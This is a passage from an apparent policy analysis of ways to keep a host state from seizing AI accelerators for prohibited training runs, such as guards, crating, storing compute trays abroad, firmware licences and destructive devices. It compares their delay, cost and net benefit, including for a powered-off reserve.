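| Average response of 10 days | 980 | 890 | 500 | 910 |
| Average response of one year | −20 | −120 | −500 | 140 |
| Hardware costs $3 billion | 110 | 220 | −140 | 820 |
| Hardware costs $10 billion | 110 | 170 | −840 | 770 |
| 24% of accelerators survive | 110 | 200 | −340 | 580 |
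| 41% survive and the host has already broken the licences | 110 | 200 | −340 | 240 |
| False destruction once in 20 years | 110 | 200 | −340 | 470 |
| The prohibited run is only 10<sup>24</sup> operations | −20 | −100 | −500 | 160 |

Response time changes the ranking most. If other states reliably acted within about ten days, guards alone would be the best choice, because the host could not restart anything useful before those states acted. If they took a year, storing the network parts would be useless and only destruction would help. Governments that are confident they would act fast therefore have less need for denial measures, though the record on sanctions and inspections gives little reason for that confidence.

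The price of the hardware largely determines how much money the half-assembled site wastes. It does not change the ranking of the options at a 1 per cent chance of seizure, but it can when seizure is less likely. At a chance of one in 1,000 a year, disable and destroy gains about $4 million on $5 billion of hardware, while guards alone lose $7 million. The insurance and the accident loss both rise with the price, so on $10 billion of hardware disable and destroy loses $32 million and guards alone become the less costly option.

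A high surviving fraction greatly weakens the case for destruction only if the licences fail too. With 24 per cent of the accelerators usable, the host still has to spend 60 days breaking the licences before it can train on those accelerators for more than a day. If the host broke the licences in advance and 41 per cent of the accelerators survived, disable and destroy would be only slightly better than storing the network parts. A false-trigger chance above about 0.7 per cent a year would then make disable and destroy the worse option.

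The last row shows the risk from small prohibited runs, which need only a few working racks. Using a finished model also needs only a few. Storing the network parts does almost nothing to stop either. Disable and destroy does better because it keeps the first racks from working until day 60, but other states would still act too late about three times in four.

These results make disable and destroy look better supported than it is, because its figures rest on guesses about how long a firmware licence would survive attack and how often a destruction order would get through. Nobody has tested either on an AI site. Storing parts in a third country is a cruder measure, but inspectors can check it by counting the boxes. An owner who distrusted the guesses could reasonably pay for both measures.

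### A powered-off reserve

The calculation is different for hardware that the owner has already decided to keep switched off, such as the cold storage in Plan A. The owner loses the $1 billion a year in depreciation with or without denial measures, so that loss should not count against them. A reserve also has no customers to disappoint and no daily repairs to slow down, so the owner can send the compute trays abroad, which a working site cannot do.

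For a reserve of the same size, and with the other assumptions unchanged, the options are:

| How the owner keeps the reserve | Host finishes the run | Chance that others act first | Annual cost and accident loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled and switched off, with guards | day 46 | 13% | $20 million | $110 million |
| In crates on site | day 70 | 33% | $25 million | $310 million |
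| Compute trays in a third country | over a year | 100% | $27 million | $970 million |
| Assembled, with licences and destructive devices | day 261, or day 84 if destruction fails | 89% | $65 million | $820 million |

Storing the trays abroad is clearly best here. Flying 300 tonnes out at $10 a kilogram costs $3 million once, and the warehouse and custodians cost $6 million a year. Including tests on some of the trays, this adds about $7 million a year to the cost of the guards. It is worth the cost if the chance of seizure is above one in 12,000 a year. It also avoids the risk that a faulty sensor destroys $5 billion of chips.

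Even crating makes sense for a reserve. It adds about three weeks of delay for perhaps $5 million a year, most of it spent on starting a tenth of the racks each year to check them. Crating was a waste at the working site because the owner had to idle good machines, and the half still running could do the prohibited work anyway.

The drawback is that the owner cannot use the reserve quickly either, because bringing the trays back, refitting them and testing the cluster would take about a month. This delay hardly matters if the reserve exists only because nobody wanted to scrap the chips. But if the reserve is meant to let its owner catch up after a rival breaks the agreement, the month could be decisive, and the owner may prefer to keep the trays installed with licences and accept the higher cost.
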